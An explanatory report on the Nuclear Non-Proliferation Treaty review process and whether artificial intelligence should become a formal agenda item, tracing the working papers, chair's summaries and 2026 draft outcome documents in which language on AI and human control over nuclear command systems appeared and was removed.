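# Should Artificial Intelligence Be a Formal Agenda Item in the Review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?

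## What is the NPT review process, and how does a subject get on its agenda?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement on who may have nuclear weapons. It entered into force in 1970. King's College London's *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a standard reference work at the treaty's meetings, lists 191 parties, including North Korea, whose withdrawal in 2003 remains legally contested. The parties hold a Review Conference roughly every five years to assess how they are carrying out the treaty, and they prepare for it in a series of shorter sessions. Artificial intelligence (AI) has come up increasingly often at these meetings, chiefly over its possible use in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The parties have never made AI a separate agenda item, and researchers disagree about whether they should.

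### The bargain and the articles

The treaty is an exchange. Five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) count as nuclear-weapon states, and they promise to work towards disarmament. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises never to acquire the bomb. All of them keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. Diplomats call disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy the treaty's three pillars. Six provisions matter for what follows:

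- Article I: the nuclear-weapon states will not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and will not help other states to make them.
- Article II: the non-nuclear-weapon states will not receive, make or otherwise acquire them.
- Article III: the non-nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards, the inspections and monitoring by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.
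- Article IV: every party has a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the parties will share equipment, materials and knowledge for it.
- Article VI: the parties will negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.
- Article VIII(3): the parties may meet every five years to review whether they are fulfilling the treaty's purposes and provisions.

The treaty has no rules for running such a review. Delegates preparing for the first conference, in 1975, worked out many of the arrangements, and much of the process still follows established practice, according to a guide from VCDNP (2023), a disarmament research centre in Vienna.

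Two later conferences built on that practice. The treaty's first term was 25 years, so in 1995 the parties had to decide whether to extend it. Non-nuclear-weapon states would lose leverage over the five nuclear-weapon states if the treaty became permanent, so in return they wanted better ways of holding those five to account. *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT* (2026), a paper from the British think tank BASIC, quotes the phrase used for this deal, "permanence with accountability". Under Decision 1 of 1995, a Preparatory Committee meets in each of the three years before a Review Conference, normally for ten working days. The parties kept the three Main Committees, which divide a conference's work by subject, and allowed smaller subsidiary bodies within them for single issues. They also agreed that a conference should look forward as well as back.

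In 2000 they went further and agreed to set aside time at preparatory sessions for specific issues. They also agreed that the sessions should consider, among other things, "developments affecting the operation and purpose of the Treaty", according to the text reprinted by King's College London. No other wording in the procedure makes it as easy to raise a new subject. A party that wants to discuss a technology the negotiators of the 1960s never imagined only has to argue that it affects how the treaty works.

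### One review cycle

The cycle that ended in 2026 began with Preparatory Committee sessions in Vienna (2023), Geneva (2024) and New York (2025). At the first session, the committee adopted a single agenda for all three. Nearly all the substantive discussion came under item 6, on preparing the review of the treaty, to which the committee gave 29 meetings over the three sessions. The timetables split that time equally between three clusters of issues and three "specific blocs". The clusters correspond roughly to the pillars, and the committee took them from the list of items that the 2022 Review Conference had used for its Main Committees. Subjects on that list therefore reappear without anyone having to argue for them, but a new subject needs a sponsor.

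The three blocs are the reserved time that the parties agreed to in 2000. The first covers disarmament and security assurances, which are promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. The second covers regional issues, above all the Middle East, and the third covers peaceful uses of nuclear energy and other provisions of the treaty.

Each session of the committee is supposed to pass a factual summary of its discussion to the next, and the last session should try to agree on recommendations to the Review Conference. But Kuramitsu (2025) reported in *States-Parties Prepare for NPT Review Conference* that no session since 2002 has adopted a chair's summary by consensus. Chairs issue summaries on their own authority instead, and even that has become difficult. In 2023, objections from Iran and Russia kept the chair's summary out of the official documents.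 So nothing guarantees that what delegates work out about AI at one session will carry over to the next.

The Review Conference lasts four weeks. It opens with three to five days of general debate, in which ministers and ambassadors set out national positions. The work then divides among Main Committee I (disarmament and security assurances), Main Committee II (non-proliferation, safeguards and regional issues) and Main Committee III (peaceful uses and other matters). Each committee held seven formal meetings in 2026, according to the chairs' reports in a United Nations (2026) transcript of the 21 May plenary. Subsidiary Body 1 held two meetings on Article VI and measures to avert the danger of nuclear war. Subsidiary Body 2 held three on regional issues, and Subsidiary Body 3 held three on improving the review process.

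About a week into the committee stage, the chairs usually release draft text based on the debate and on working papers, the documents in which parties set out their views and proposals. The committees are supposed to give the conference President agreed reports by the end of the third week. Between 2000 and the publication of the VCDNP guide in 2023, no committee adopted a substantive report. Even when a committee came close, delegations were reluctant to commit to text on one pillar while still fighting over another. So the President assembles a draft outcome document, which contains the conclusions and commitments that the conference hopes to adopt. Delegations spend the last week negotiating it in plenary, in private consultations and sometimes in a closed group of 15 to 25 states.

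Review conferences end without an agreed document about as often as they reach one. A table in *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, lists five of the first ten (1980, 1990, 2005, 2015 and 2022) as ending without one. The 2026 conference also failed to agree on one. The table counts 1995 as a success, though that conference adopted decisions rather than a full review of the treaty's record. The last success, in 2010, was partial because the parties agreed only on an action plan, and the President issued the review of the preceding years on his own authority.

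### What consensus means in the room

The rules of procedure do provide for voting. Under rule 28, a simple majority of those present and voting decides procedural questions. On substantive questions, the President must first defer the vote for 48 hours and seek agreement. After that, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of all participating states. If delegates dispute whether a question is procedural, the President decides, and a majority can overturn that decision. Read literally, these rules might allow a simple majority to add a subject to the agenda.

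In practice, the parties do not vote. VCDNP found in 2023 that they had never voted even on procedure, including when agenda disputes paralysed the 2005 Review Conference and the 2007 preparatory session. Delegates fear that a vote would devalue whatever they adopted and damage the treaty in the long run. The required 48-hour delay before a vote also makes voting on the outcome document impractical, since negotiations on it usually run to the final hours.

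Consensus here means that no party objects. The President asks whether he may take it that the conference wishes to adopt a text, waits, and announces that it is so decided. The transcript in United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026) shows him taking delegates through the procedural report this way, section by section, on the last morning of the 2026 conference. A party can dislike a decision without blocking it. According to WILPF's *NPT News in Review* (2026), the newsletter of a women's peace organisation, the American delegation had apparently wanted a vote on Iran's election as a vice-president of the conference, but other states dissuaded it. Four states instead dissociated themselves from the election, and a footnote in the procedural report records this.

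That option matters for any new agenda item because a state that is merely sceptical can let the item through, although any state determined to stop it can do so alone.

### The 2026 agenda, and where AI fits in it

At its last session, in May 2025, the Preparatory Committee adopted the draft agenda for the 2026 conference and decided which Main Committee would take each item. King's College London reprints the agenda and the decision. Items 1 to 15 are mostly housekeeping, such as the election of the President, the rules of procedure, costs and the general debate. The entire review of the treaty falls under items 16 and 17. Delegates took up the Main Committees' reports under item 18 and the final documents under item 19.

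Item 16 is the review of the treaty's operation. Its heading refers to the 1995 decisions and resolution, the 2000 Final Document and the 2010 action plan, the main texts the parties have agreed on since 1995. The item's lettered parts mostly go through the treaty article by article. Item 17 is looser, covering the treaty's role in international peace and security and measures to strengthen its implementation. All three Main Committees received it.

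Most of the concern about AI relates to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), meaning the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state detects an attack and decides on, orders or withholds nuclear use. Software that sorted early-warning data for duty officers would be part of NC3, for example. Governments that worry about this usually call for human control, the principle that people and not machines decide on nuclear use. (Article I mentions "control" as well, but there it is about who holds the weapons.)

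Governments have no agreed definition of human control, and the wordings collected in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process* (Alvira, 2025) differ in scope. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2025, South Korea wanted it for every action critical to "informing and executing" such decisions, which would include much of the analysis that comes before an order. The African Group asked for human control over the weapons and their delivery systems. A government could accept the American and Chinese wording and still reject the African Group's.

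| Agenda entry (2026) | Main Committee | Subject | AI questions that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16(a) | I | Articles I, II, VI and VII; disarmament and international peace and security | AI in NC3, human control, the risk of accidental nuclear war |
| 16(b) | I | Security assurances | Few |
| 16(c) | II | Article III; safeguards; nuclear-weapon-free zones | AI in the IAEA's inspection and monitoring work |
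| 16(d) | III | Article IV; peaceful uses | AI in civilian nuclear power and research |
| 16(e) | III | Other provisions of the treaty | Whatever is left over |
| 17 | I, II and III | Strengthening the treaty's implementation | Almost any proposal with a link to the treaty |

The parties have not formally assigned AI to these headings, but the wording covers it. At the 2025 preparatory session, the African Group, Brazil and South Korea all spoke about AI and nuclear weapons in the disarmament cluster without needing a new agenda item. A President may call a speaker to order for straying from the subject under discussion, but a speaker is unlikely to stray from headings this broad.

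Item 16(b) is the exception. It names a subject, security assurances, and cites two Security Council resolutions but no article of the treaty. A subject can therefore appear on the agenda without being tied to a treaty article. But security assurances had long-standing support from the parties, who addressed them in both the 1995 decisions and the 2000 Final Document. AI has no comparable support, since no Review Conference has adopted any text on it.

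### Five things that "on the agenda" can mean

In 2025 Costa Rica called for the "urgent integration" of AI and other technologies into the governance of the non-proliferation regime. A delegate could take that as a request for anything from more speeches to a permanent agenda item. That range includes at least five options, which differ in who has to agree and in what lasting results they produce.

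Any delegation can mention AI in a speech without others' agreement, but the mention leaves little record. In the last cycle, the Secretariat wrote summary records of the general debate at preparatory sessions but not of ordinary cluster meetings, so a remark about AI in a cluster meeting may be recorded only in the delegation's own text.

A party or group can also submit a working paper without anyone else's consent, and the Secretariat circulates it as a document of the meeting. Working papers are not binding, but chairs draw on them when drafting, so their language can end up in a negotiated text. In 2025 the Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear-weapon states, submitted a working paper on "emerging technologies", the diplomatic label for AI, cyber, quantum, space and similar fields. Alvira describes it as the first document dedicated to the subject within the NPT framework.

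A paragraph in an outcome document is much harder to get. Every party has to accept the whole document, so a dispute over Ukraine or the Middle East could block it even if no one objected to the wording on AI. If the paragraph were adopted, it would be a political commitment, and later conferences would probably have to review it, since the heading of item 16 lists earlier agreed texts to take into account.

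Reserved meeting time could be a block at preparatory sessions, a subsidiary body at the conference or just one afternoon. It guarantees a discussion but not a result, and it lapses unless the parties renew it. Irreversibility, the principle that dismantled arsenals should be as hard as possible to rebuild, is a useful comparison. Groups of states issued joint statements on it in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In the 2025 statement, Norway, speaking for 30 states including the United Kingdom, asked for time to discuss irreversibility at the Review Conference and throughout the next cycle, but not for an agenda item. When the 2026 conference set up its three subsidiary bodies, none had irreversibility as its stated topic.

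A standing agenda item would give AI its own line and its own meeting time in every session of every cycle. Hardly any subject has this, and none has it permanently, because the parties adopt new agendas each cycle and an existing item stays only if no party objects. Security assurances come closest, with a line in item 16 and a share of one of the blocs. The Middle East has a bloc and, by custom, a subsidiary body, but the agenda refers to it only through the 1995 resolution named in the heading of item 16. That resolution, which was part of the deal to make the treaty permanent, also gave the Middle East its place in the timetable.

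## How did AI enter the review process before 2026?

AI entered the review process through an older worry that a nuclear war might start by accident or through a misreading of events. The delegates who first raised AI often did not name it, and wrote instead about "human control" or "emerging technologies". Alvira observes that diplomats tend to use "AI" and "emerging technology" interchangeably, so it is not always clear which technology an early sentence was about.

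### 2022: a pledge and a failed draft

Three of the five nuclear-weapon states submitted a joint working paper on 29 July 2022, three days before that year's Review Conference opened in New York. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), France, the United Kingdom and the United States listed nine measures for reducing nuclear risk that they thought the conference could endorse. In the seventh, they committed to keeping "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

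The paper does not mention AI. Its sponsors called the pledge consistent with "long-standing policy", so they were describing what they already did and conceded nothing. Still, the wording lasted. The American government used nearly the same language in its Nuclear Posture Review that October, and South Korea's 2025 request repeats it almost word for word.

China and Russia did not sign. Russia could hardly have signed a document whose opening paragraph condemned its invasion of Ukraine and its "reckless nuclear actions". The pledge therefore reached the conference as the position of three allied governments and committed only them.

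The risk reduction section of the NPT Review Conference President's draft outcome document would have committed the nuclear-weapon states to more regular dialogue, among themselves and with the other parties, on doctrines, arsenals, the causes of international tension and, last on the list, "the potential implications of emerging technologies". The section has counterparts to several measures in the three-state paper, including not targeting other states, giving leaders more time to decide and keeping crisis communication lines open, but it has no counterpart to the paper's measure on human control.

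Williams (2024), in *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*, counted 27 uses of the word "technology" in the draft. Only one concerned the effect of emerging technologies on nuclear risk or disarmament. Many of the others concerned civilian nuclear technology, such as reactors and medical isotopes. Williams also quotes a commitment by the nuclear-weapon states to "better understand and minimize vulnerabilities" linked to disruptive new technologies. This was firmer than the promise of dialogue, but she points out that nobody had worked out how they would do it.

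One provision in the draft could have given the subject a recurring place in the review process. It called on the nuclear-weapon states to report on their risk-reduction commitments at future preparatory sessions and at the next Review Conference. Delegates could then have asked at each meeting what those states had done about emerging technologies, without adding an agenda item. But Russia blocked consensus on the document, so the provision was not adopted. AI had entered the process only through a working paper that did not name it and half a sentence that the parties had not agreed to.

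### 2024: one sentence in 152 paragraphs

Between the conferences, the United States tried to raise AI in the P5 process, the talks among the five nuclear-weapon states about their treaty obligations. Williams doubted that those talks would get far while the war in Ukraine continued. In February 2024, she proposed that interested parties form a science and technology working group, co-chaired by one nuclear-weapon state and one non-nuclear-weapon state. Such a group can start work without a place on the agenda.

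The Preparatory Committee met in Geneva in the summer of 2024, chaired by Rakhmetullin of Kazakhstan. The NPT Preparatory Committee's *Chair's summary* (2024) mentions AI in one of its 152 paragraphs. That paragraph reports that "some States parties" supported further work by the nuclear-weapon states on reducing risk, including the risk that technologies such as AI and offensive cyber capabilities would multiply nuclear dangers. The summary also records a remark about the unknown impact of "new and disruptive technologies" on deterrence. A later reference to "new and emerging nuclear technologies" is about reactors.

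On this evidence, it would be an exaggeration to say that calls to discuss AI were widespread in 2024. The Chair wrote "many States parties" when discussing the modernisation of arsenals, the test-ban treaty and the humanitarian consequences of nuclear use, but he did not use that phrase for AI.

His labels were not very reliable, though. The NPT Preparatory Committee's *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2024) covers the last morning, when delegates debated the revised draft of the summary. Shen Jian of China said it was very difficult to get the numbers right, and cited a view attributed to one state that he remembered hearing from many. Kmentt of Austria had the opposite complaint, that the draft credited "some States" with points only one had made. "Some" may therefore mean one delegation or dozens.

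Eighteen delegations, two of them representing groups of states, spoke that morning before the Chair gave up on consensus. They objected to passages on nuclear sharing, Israel, the Zaporizhzhia power plant in Ukraine and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of them mentioned AI. The sentence on AI may have been uncontroversial, or it may have mattered too little for anyone to raise. It contained no request more specific than "further work", so there was little to oppose.

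In the same summary, the Chair recorded requests to give other subjects a formal place in the review, but no such request for AI. Some parties asked for a subsidiary body on nuclear disarmament at the 2026 conference, and some for another on security assurances. Others wanted a standing committee to monitor disarmament steps, or dedicated meeting time for national reports. The summary has little standing, however, because the Chair stated in its first paragraph that it was not agreed language.

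### 2025: the Stockholm Initiative's working paper

AI was discussed more fully the following spring. On 25 April 2025, three days before the last preparatory session opened in New York, the 14 members of the Stockholm Initiative submitted *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies* (2025) as working paper WP.35. The sponsors included Germany and Sweden, along with countries outside Europe such as Argentina, Canada, Ethiopia, Japan, Kazakhstan and South Korea. The paper covers AI alongside cyber capabilities and space technology, and discusses both risks and benefits.

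They began by recalling that "a call was made" at the 2022 Review Conference for more dialogue on emerging technologies. This referred to the promise in the failed draft, but they did not mention that the parties had never adopted it. Unadopted language can stay in use when a group interested in the subject cites it in the next review cycle as part of the history.

Most of the paper falls under the disarmament pillar. The sponsors warned that AI in nuclear weapons systems or decision-making could contribute to misinterpretations. They listed faulty design, biased data or algorithms, deliberate misuse, and the way AI applications might interact with an ongoing conflict as sources of error. In their cyber example, an intruder who falsified warning signals could convince leaders that an attack was imminent when there was none. They also noted that many NC3 systems depend on satellites for early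 warning and communications, so an attack on a satellite could blind a government in a crisis.

The sponsors also conceded that managing emerging technologies "is not a direct implementation of article VI", the disarmament article, though they wrote that it can play "a supportive role". A government opposed to a formal item on AI could quote them to argue that the subject is secondary to what the treaty requires.

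The sponsors were hopeful about AI's role in non-proliferation. They expected it to help analysts search satellite and sensor data for signs of treaty violations, and to help IAEA inspectors spot anomalies. They said less about peaceful uses. They recognized the benefits in general terms and looked forward to an IAEA symposium on AI and nuclear energy, planned for December 2025.

Their recommendations to the 2026 Review Conference were uneven in the same way:

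| Pillar | Request | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Commit to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Nuclear-weapon states |
| Disarmament | Commit not to attack or interfere with other states' NC3 | Nuclear-weapon states |
| Disarmament | Discuss the effects of emerging technologies on NC3, in the P5 process and with other parties | Nuclear-weapon states |
| Disarmament | Carry out "fail-safe reviews", independent checks on the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems | Nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so |
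| Disarmament | Report regularly on steps to reduce the risks of emerging technologies | All parties, especially the nuclear-weapon states |
| Non-proliferation | Explore how the technologies could strengthen verification | All parties, especially the technically advanced |
| Non-proliferation and peaceful uses | Discuss how AI, cyber and space technologies could help the IAEA | All parties |
| All three | Support education and training, with broad access | All parties |

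The demanding requests are all addressed to the nuclear-weapon states. The request for regular reporting comes closest to a lasting procedure, since it would bring the subject up again at intervals, but the sponsors presented it as part of an existing reporting commitment. They did not ask for an agenda item, a subsidiary body or reserved meeting time.

They were also inconsistent about which decisions humans should control. In one paragraph they wanted human control and involvement in decisions that "could lead to" nuclear use. In the next, they insisted that decisions on both "deployment or employment" must remain with humans, which would cover where a state stations its weapons as well as whether it fires them. The formal recommendation is narrower than either paragraph, covering only decisions to use the weapons. Since fourteen friendly governments had trouble keeping to one formula in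 a five-page paper, the treaty's 191 parties would probably find it harder.

### What delegations said in 2025

Alvira quotes six speeches from the session that touched on AI or related technologies, all by non-nuclear-weapon states or groups of them. In the general debate, Costa Rica made its call for "urgent integration", naming quantum computing and autonomous systems along with AI, but did not propose a procedure. Indonesia spoke of the "unknown risks" of new technologies in weapons of mass destruction and wanted "meaningful and effective human control". The Holy See, a party to the treaty, was concerned about cyber vulnerabilities in command and early-warning systems and thought "autonomous components" made them worse.

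States took sharper positions in the disarmament cluster. The African Group objected to "any attempt" to bring AI applications into the management of nuclear weapons. This goes further than demanding human control, because it would rule out AI tools even where a person made every decision. The Stockholm Initiative had treated such tools as a risk for governments to manage.

Brazil asked the meeting to consider how AI in nuclear command and control might affect the risk of conflict. It also argued that, apart from the danger of an accident, these technologies could encourage states to enlarge and improve their arsenals. This argument connects AI to Article VI more directly than the Stockholm Initiative did, because that article also commits the parties to negotiate an end to the nuclear arms race.

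South Korea made the most precise request. It recommended that the 2026 conference call on all the nuclear-weapon states to endorse human control in the broad terms of the 2022 joint paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. It said that 63 states had agreed to this at a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, and that the Stockholm Initiative had put the same call to the committee. The second claim is slightly overstated, because the Stockholm Initiative welcomed the joint paper's broad wording but made a narrower recommendation about decisions to use nuclear weapons.

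South Korea's request also shows that the initiative had shifted from nuclear-weapon states to a non-nuclear-weapon state. In 2022 three nuclear-weapon states had described their own policy. Three years later South Korea quoted their words and asked the conference to press all five nuclear-weapon states to accept them.

AI was still a secondary subject at the session. Open Nuclear Network's *The 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* says the topic that took "centre stage" was transparency and accountability, meaning how openly the nuclear-weapon states report on their arsenals and doctrines. Alvira, who favours more discussion of AI, calls what delegates had said about it so far "surface-level".

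### Did anyone ask for a standing item?

Apparently, no state asked for AI to be a formal agenda item before 2026. No such request appears in the six statements, the Stockholm Initiative's paper or the 2024 Chair's summary. Costa Rica's word "integration" could be read to include an agenda item, but Costa Rica did not say so. Brazil wanted the meeting to consider AI, which was possible under the existing headings. South Korea wanted a sentence about AI in the outcome document.

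Six statements are a small sample. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* lists more than 100 states that spoke in the general debate alone, and one of them may have suggested an AI item in passing. A serious proposal would probably have been recorded more clearly. In 2024, for example, the Chair recorded that some states wanted a subsidiary body on security assurances.

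A plausible reason for the silence is that an agenda item would give the governments that cared most about AI more time to make requests but would not oblige anyone to answer them. These governments wanted the nuclear-weapon states to take steps such as making a pledge, reporting on risks, or leaving other states' command systems alone, and they could already ask for that under the disarmament heading.

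Outside experts, too, mostly called only for discussion. In *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*, the European Leadership Network urged "a more comprehensive discussion" of military and civilian uses at the 2026 conference. Alvira addressed the idea of making AI a formal agenda item and advised the parties to approach that idea carefully.

### How the 2025 session ended

The 2025 requests could become agreed text before the Review Conference only through the recommendations of the last preparatory session. The Chair, Harold Agyeman of Ghana, tried to get the recommendations adopted. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* lists his draft recommendations of 5 May and a revised version of 8 May, the day before the session closed.

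The committee adopted neither. Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball (2025), in *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*, reported from diplomatic sources that delegates had nearly agreed on a separate package for strengthening the review process. Disputes among some of the nuclear-weapon states, including China, blocked that package on the final day, and its failure ended further effort on the recommendations. Nothing in their account suggests that AI was a cause.

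The 2026 conference therefore began with no agenda item or agreed recommendation on AI, and those who wanted the issue addressed had to make their case again using their working paper and speeches.

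## What happened to the AI language at the 2026 Review Conference?

Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, the President of the Review Conference, added a reference to artificial intelligence to the draft outcome document on 13 May 2026 and removed it in the draft he circulated early on 21 May. He also removed a call for human control that had been in the text since his first draft. The new draft still mentioned the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies, but the parties did not adopt that language either, because the conference broke down, chiefly over a sentence about Iran.

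### Before the first draft

When the conference opened on 27 April, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that AI and quantum computing were adding to the nuclear danger, the United Nations reported. He repeated the UN's view that humanity must never give up control over nuclear weapons for as long as they exist. He was stating a principle, and the report of his speech mentions no proposal about the agenda. A Secretary-General also has no vote on the parties' text.

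Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, seems to have expected little on AI from the conference. According to a summary on Citizen Portal, a website that condenses public meetings, she pointed to talks in Geneva and elsewhere on AI in nuclear command and control, and added that the NPT review might not address military AI directly. The summary paraphrases her, so her exact words may have been more careful.

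None of the first 15 working papers listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, has AI or emerging technologies in its title. The papers date from 26 February to 10 March, and their subjects include naval reactors, cancer treatment and the test-ban treaty. The one most likely to touch on AI is WP.12, a paper by several states on reducing the risk of nuclear conflict. Parties often submit papers late, as the Stockholm Initiative did in 2025, so the list doesn't rule out later papers about AI.

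Researchers also raised AI outside the formal meetings. WILPF advertised a 5 May side event about emerging technologies and nuclear weapon risks. Its topics included AI, global sensor coverage and missile defence. Viet circulated his first draft on 6 May.

### Five drafts

Sources disagree about the number of drafts. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that Viet spoke of "four versions" on the last day. He described all four as revised to suit the parties, so he may have been leaving out the first draft. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) counts five, which is correct if one includes every text that Viet circulated to the delegations.

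The last draft also has two names. The United Nations called it Rev. 4, while *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), a nuclear policy researcher's account of the final day, calls it CRP.4 (a CRP, or conference room paper, is a text for use during the meeting). These are evidently the same document, because both accounts describe the same bracketed sentence on Iran and the same main deletions.

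| Draft | Date | Human control | AI and emerging technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP.2, the "zero draft" | 6 May | "effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times" | Parties to work towards measures against the risks of "emerging technologies"; no mention of AI |
| Rev. 1 | 13 May | "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons", at all times | The same request, with "in particular artificial intelligence" added |
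| Rev. 2 | 17 May | The same, but "full and effective" | AI still named; parties also to "maximize the potential benefits" |
| Rev. 3 | 21 May | Nothing | "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| CRP.4 | 22 May | Nothing | The same phrase as in Rev. 3 |

The full wording of the first three drafts comes from two unofficial comparisons. One *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026) compares the zero draft with Rev. 1, and another *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026) compares Rev. 1 with Rev. 2. Both carry a notice that their content is user-generated and unverified, but their wording on AI and human control matches the phrases that the United Nations, Elbahtimy and the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, each quoted separately.

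Viet released the zero draft midway through the second week. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that in 2022 delegates had waited until the final week for a comparable text. The passage on human control was paragraph 61 of 91, among those on Article VI. It opened with concern about unspecified "recent developments with far reaching implications". It then called for human control, for "transparent and evidence-based discussions among States parties", and for measures against both interference in communications and command systems and the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces. If both kinds of forces depend on the same satellites, for example, an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. The passage already went further than the failed draft of 2022.

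In Rev. 1, Viet named AI but also narrowed the clause on human control. The earlier phrase, control "over nuclear weapons", could cover where a state deploys them and how it targets them, while Rev. 1 covered only decisions to employ them. The narrower wording is close to what the American and Chinese presidents affirmed in 2024. The words "control and involvement" match the three-state paper of 2022, but Viet left out its broader reference to "informing and executing" a decision. A government could have let software sort its early-warning data and still complied with Rev. 1, provided that people made the decision to fire.

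Viet also added a clause welcoming the nuclear-weapon states' own statements on human control. Crediting those governments for what they had already said probably made the paragraph easier for them to accept.

In Rev. 2, Viet kept the reference to AI, cut the two examples of danger, and asked the parties to maximise the benefits of emerging technologies for disarmament and non-proliferation. The Stockholm Initiative had made much the same case for benefits the year before. Viet also changed the wording relevant to a continuing process. The earlier drafts had asked for discussions to build confidence and, in a separate sentence, for engagement towards agreed measures. He combined the two requests, asking the parties to hold discussions "with a view to agreeing measures" against the risks.

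He did not specify where or when they would hold them. Even the strongest of the paragraph's three versions was only a call to discuss AI, and none mentioned an agenda item, a subsidiary body or reserved meeting time.

In *One Day To Go*, Elbahtimy (2026) compared Rev. 3 with Rev. 2 on the day Rev. 3 came out. Viet had cut the operative paragraphs, which contain the commitments, from 93 to 45. The paragraph on human control and AI was gone, and the phrase about risks and benefits appeared instead as one item in a list of topics for reducing risk. The surrounding language was also weakened, from urging the nuclear-weapon states to "agree to measures necessary to prevent nuclear war" to calling on them to "explore voluntary measures". AI had apparently gone from a subject for all the parties to discuss, with the aim of agreeing on measures, to an optional one for the five nuclear-weapon states.

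The phrase survived in CRP.4. The United Nations account lists it in the final text and confirms that the references to human control were gone. Elbahtimy's comparison shows that Viet had cut the AI language a day before CRP.4. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) is right that the final text did not mention AI, but it describes the removal as one of the changes made in CRP.4.

After all this redrafting, the text on emerging technologies was again close to the 2022 version. The main difference was that it mentioned benefits as well as risks.

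### Who wanted stronger language?

Several parties criticised the zero draft for not sufficiently addressing the threats from integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). They also worried about the effect of emerging technology on deterrence between rivals, especially in a crisis. Many states supported the sentence on human control, but several wanted to go further and require the nuclear-weapon states to ensure such control in any decision on nuclear use.

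The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* attributes the words "in particular artificial intelligence" in Rev. 1 to this pressure, but does not name the states that applied it. South Korea, Brazil, the African Group and members of the Stockholm Initiative may have been among them, since they had raised the subject in 2025, but this is a guess.

Those states got part of what they wanted. Viet's text named AI and referred to decisions on nuclear use. The conference would have called for human control in general terms and welcomed what the nuclear-weapon states had said about it, without requiring them or anyone else to maintain it.

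### Did Russia alone object?

Rauf wrote that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command and control and had insisted on wording "so hedged as to be meaningless". His account deserves some weight because he formerly headed verification and security policy at the IAEA, served on NPT delegations for much of the period since 1987, and was sending comparisons of the last two drafts to diplomats in Vienna. He also blamed Washington as much as Moscow for the condition of the treaty, so he was not trying to excuse the other nuclear-weapon states.

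Russian opposition would also fit the earlier record. Of the five nuclear-weapon states, only Russia had joined neither the 2022 paper nor the 2024 American-Chinese statement on human control, so a paragraph welcoming such statements would have given Russia less credit than the other four.

The word "alone" is harder to support. The Arms Control Association's reports from the conference name Russia as an opponent of several passages. Russia and the United States opposed a call for pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, and Russia thought the word "norm" too abstract for the ban on nuclear testing. The same reports record demands for stronger language on AI but name no objector.

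Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme, did not treat AI as a leading dispute either. After delegates' first reading of the zero draft, NPT News in Review's *Ripping Out the Roots of the Atomic Bomb* (2026) listed the main points of division on disarmament: nuclear sharing (the stationing of American weapons in allied countries), nuclear testing, the humanitarian consequences of nuclear use and the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The list was openly incomplete, so there may have been a less visible dispute over AI, but a lone Russian campaign against the AI paragraph was not among the disputes that stood out to observers at that stage.

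Two other accounts suggest that Russia may not have been alone in opposing the AI paragraph. Elbahtimy expected the cuts in Rev. 3 to ease the objections of "states reluctant to commit to binding constraints on military AI", but did not name them. Flatoff and Kimball reported that the five nuclear-weapon states had worked together to strip from the text specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of nuclear weapons. This does not prove that all five opposed the AI paragraph, but it makes it risky to assume that only one did.

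The public record cannot settle what happened to the AI language, because the decisive talks were private. On Monday 18 May, Viet opened Rev. 2 for comment in a plenary that observers could attend. According to the United Nations transcript, he asked delegates to take the text in order, beginning with the preamble. Russia proposed deleting a reference to disarmament from the first paragraph, and China supported the deletion. After two full sessions, delegates had not finished the preamble's 19 paragraphs. The AI passage was operative paragraph 59, the 78th paragraph to be discussed in that order.

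On Tuesday Viet moved the talks behind closed doors. NPT News in Review's *The Arts of Transparency and Compromise* (2026) had described Monday's open meeting as an attempt to avoid the secrecy in which small groups of states had rewritten earlier outcome documents. The AI language was removed between that Tuesday and early Thursday, and there is no public record of who asked for its removal. Rauf may have heard from someone in the room, but the available evidence supports only the weaker claim that Russia probably objected and others may have too.

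It is also possible that nobody fought very hard over the paragraph. Viet was cutting the document by half, and in the same draft he removed every reference to New START, the expired American-Russian treaty on strategic weapons, as well as the proposal to keep nuclear forces at the lowest feasible level of alert. A paragraph that even one nuclear-weapon state disliked was easy to drop in a cut of that size, particularly if its supporters had more urgent demands.

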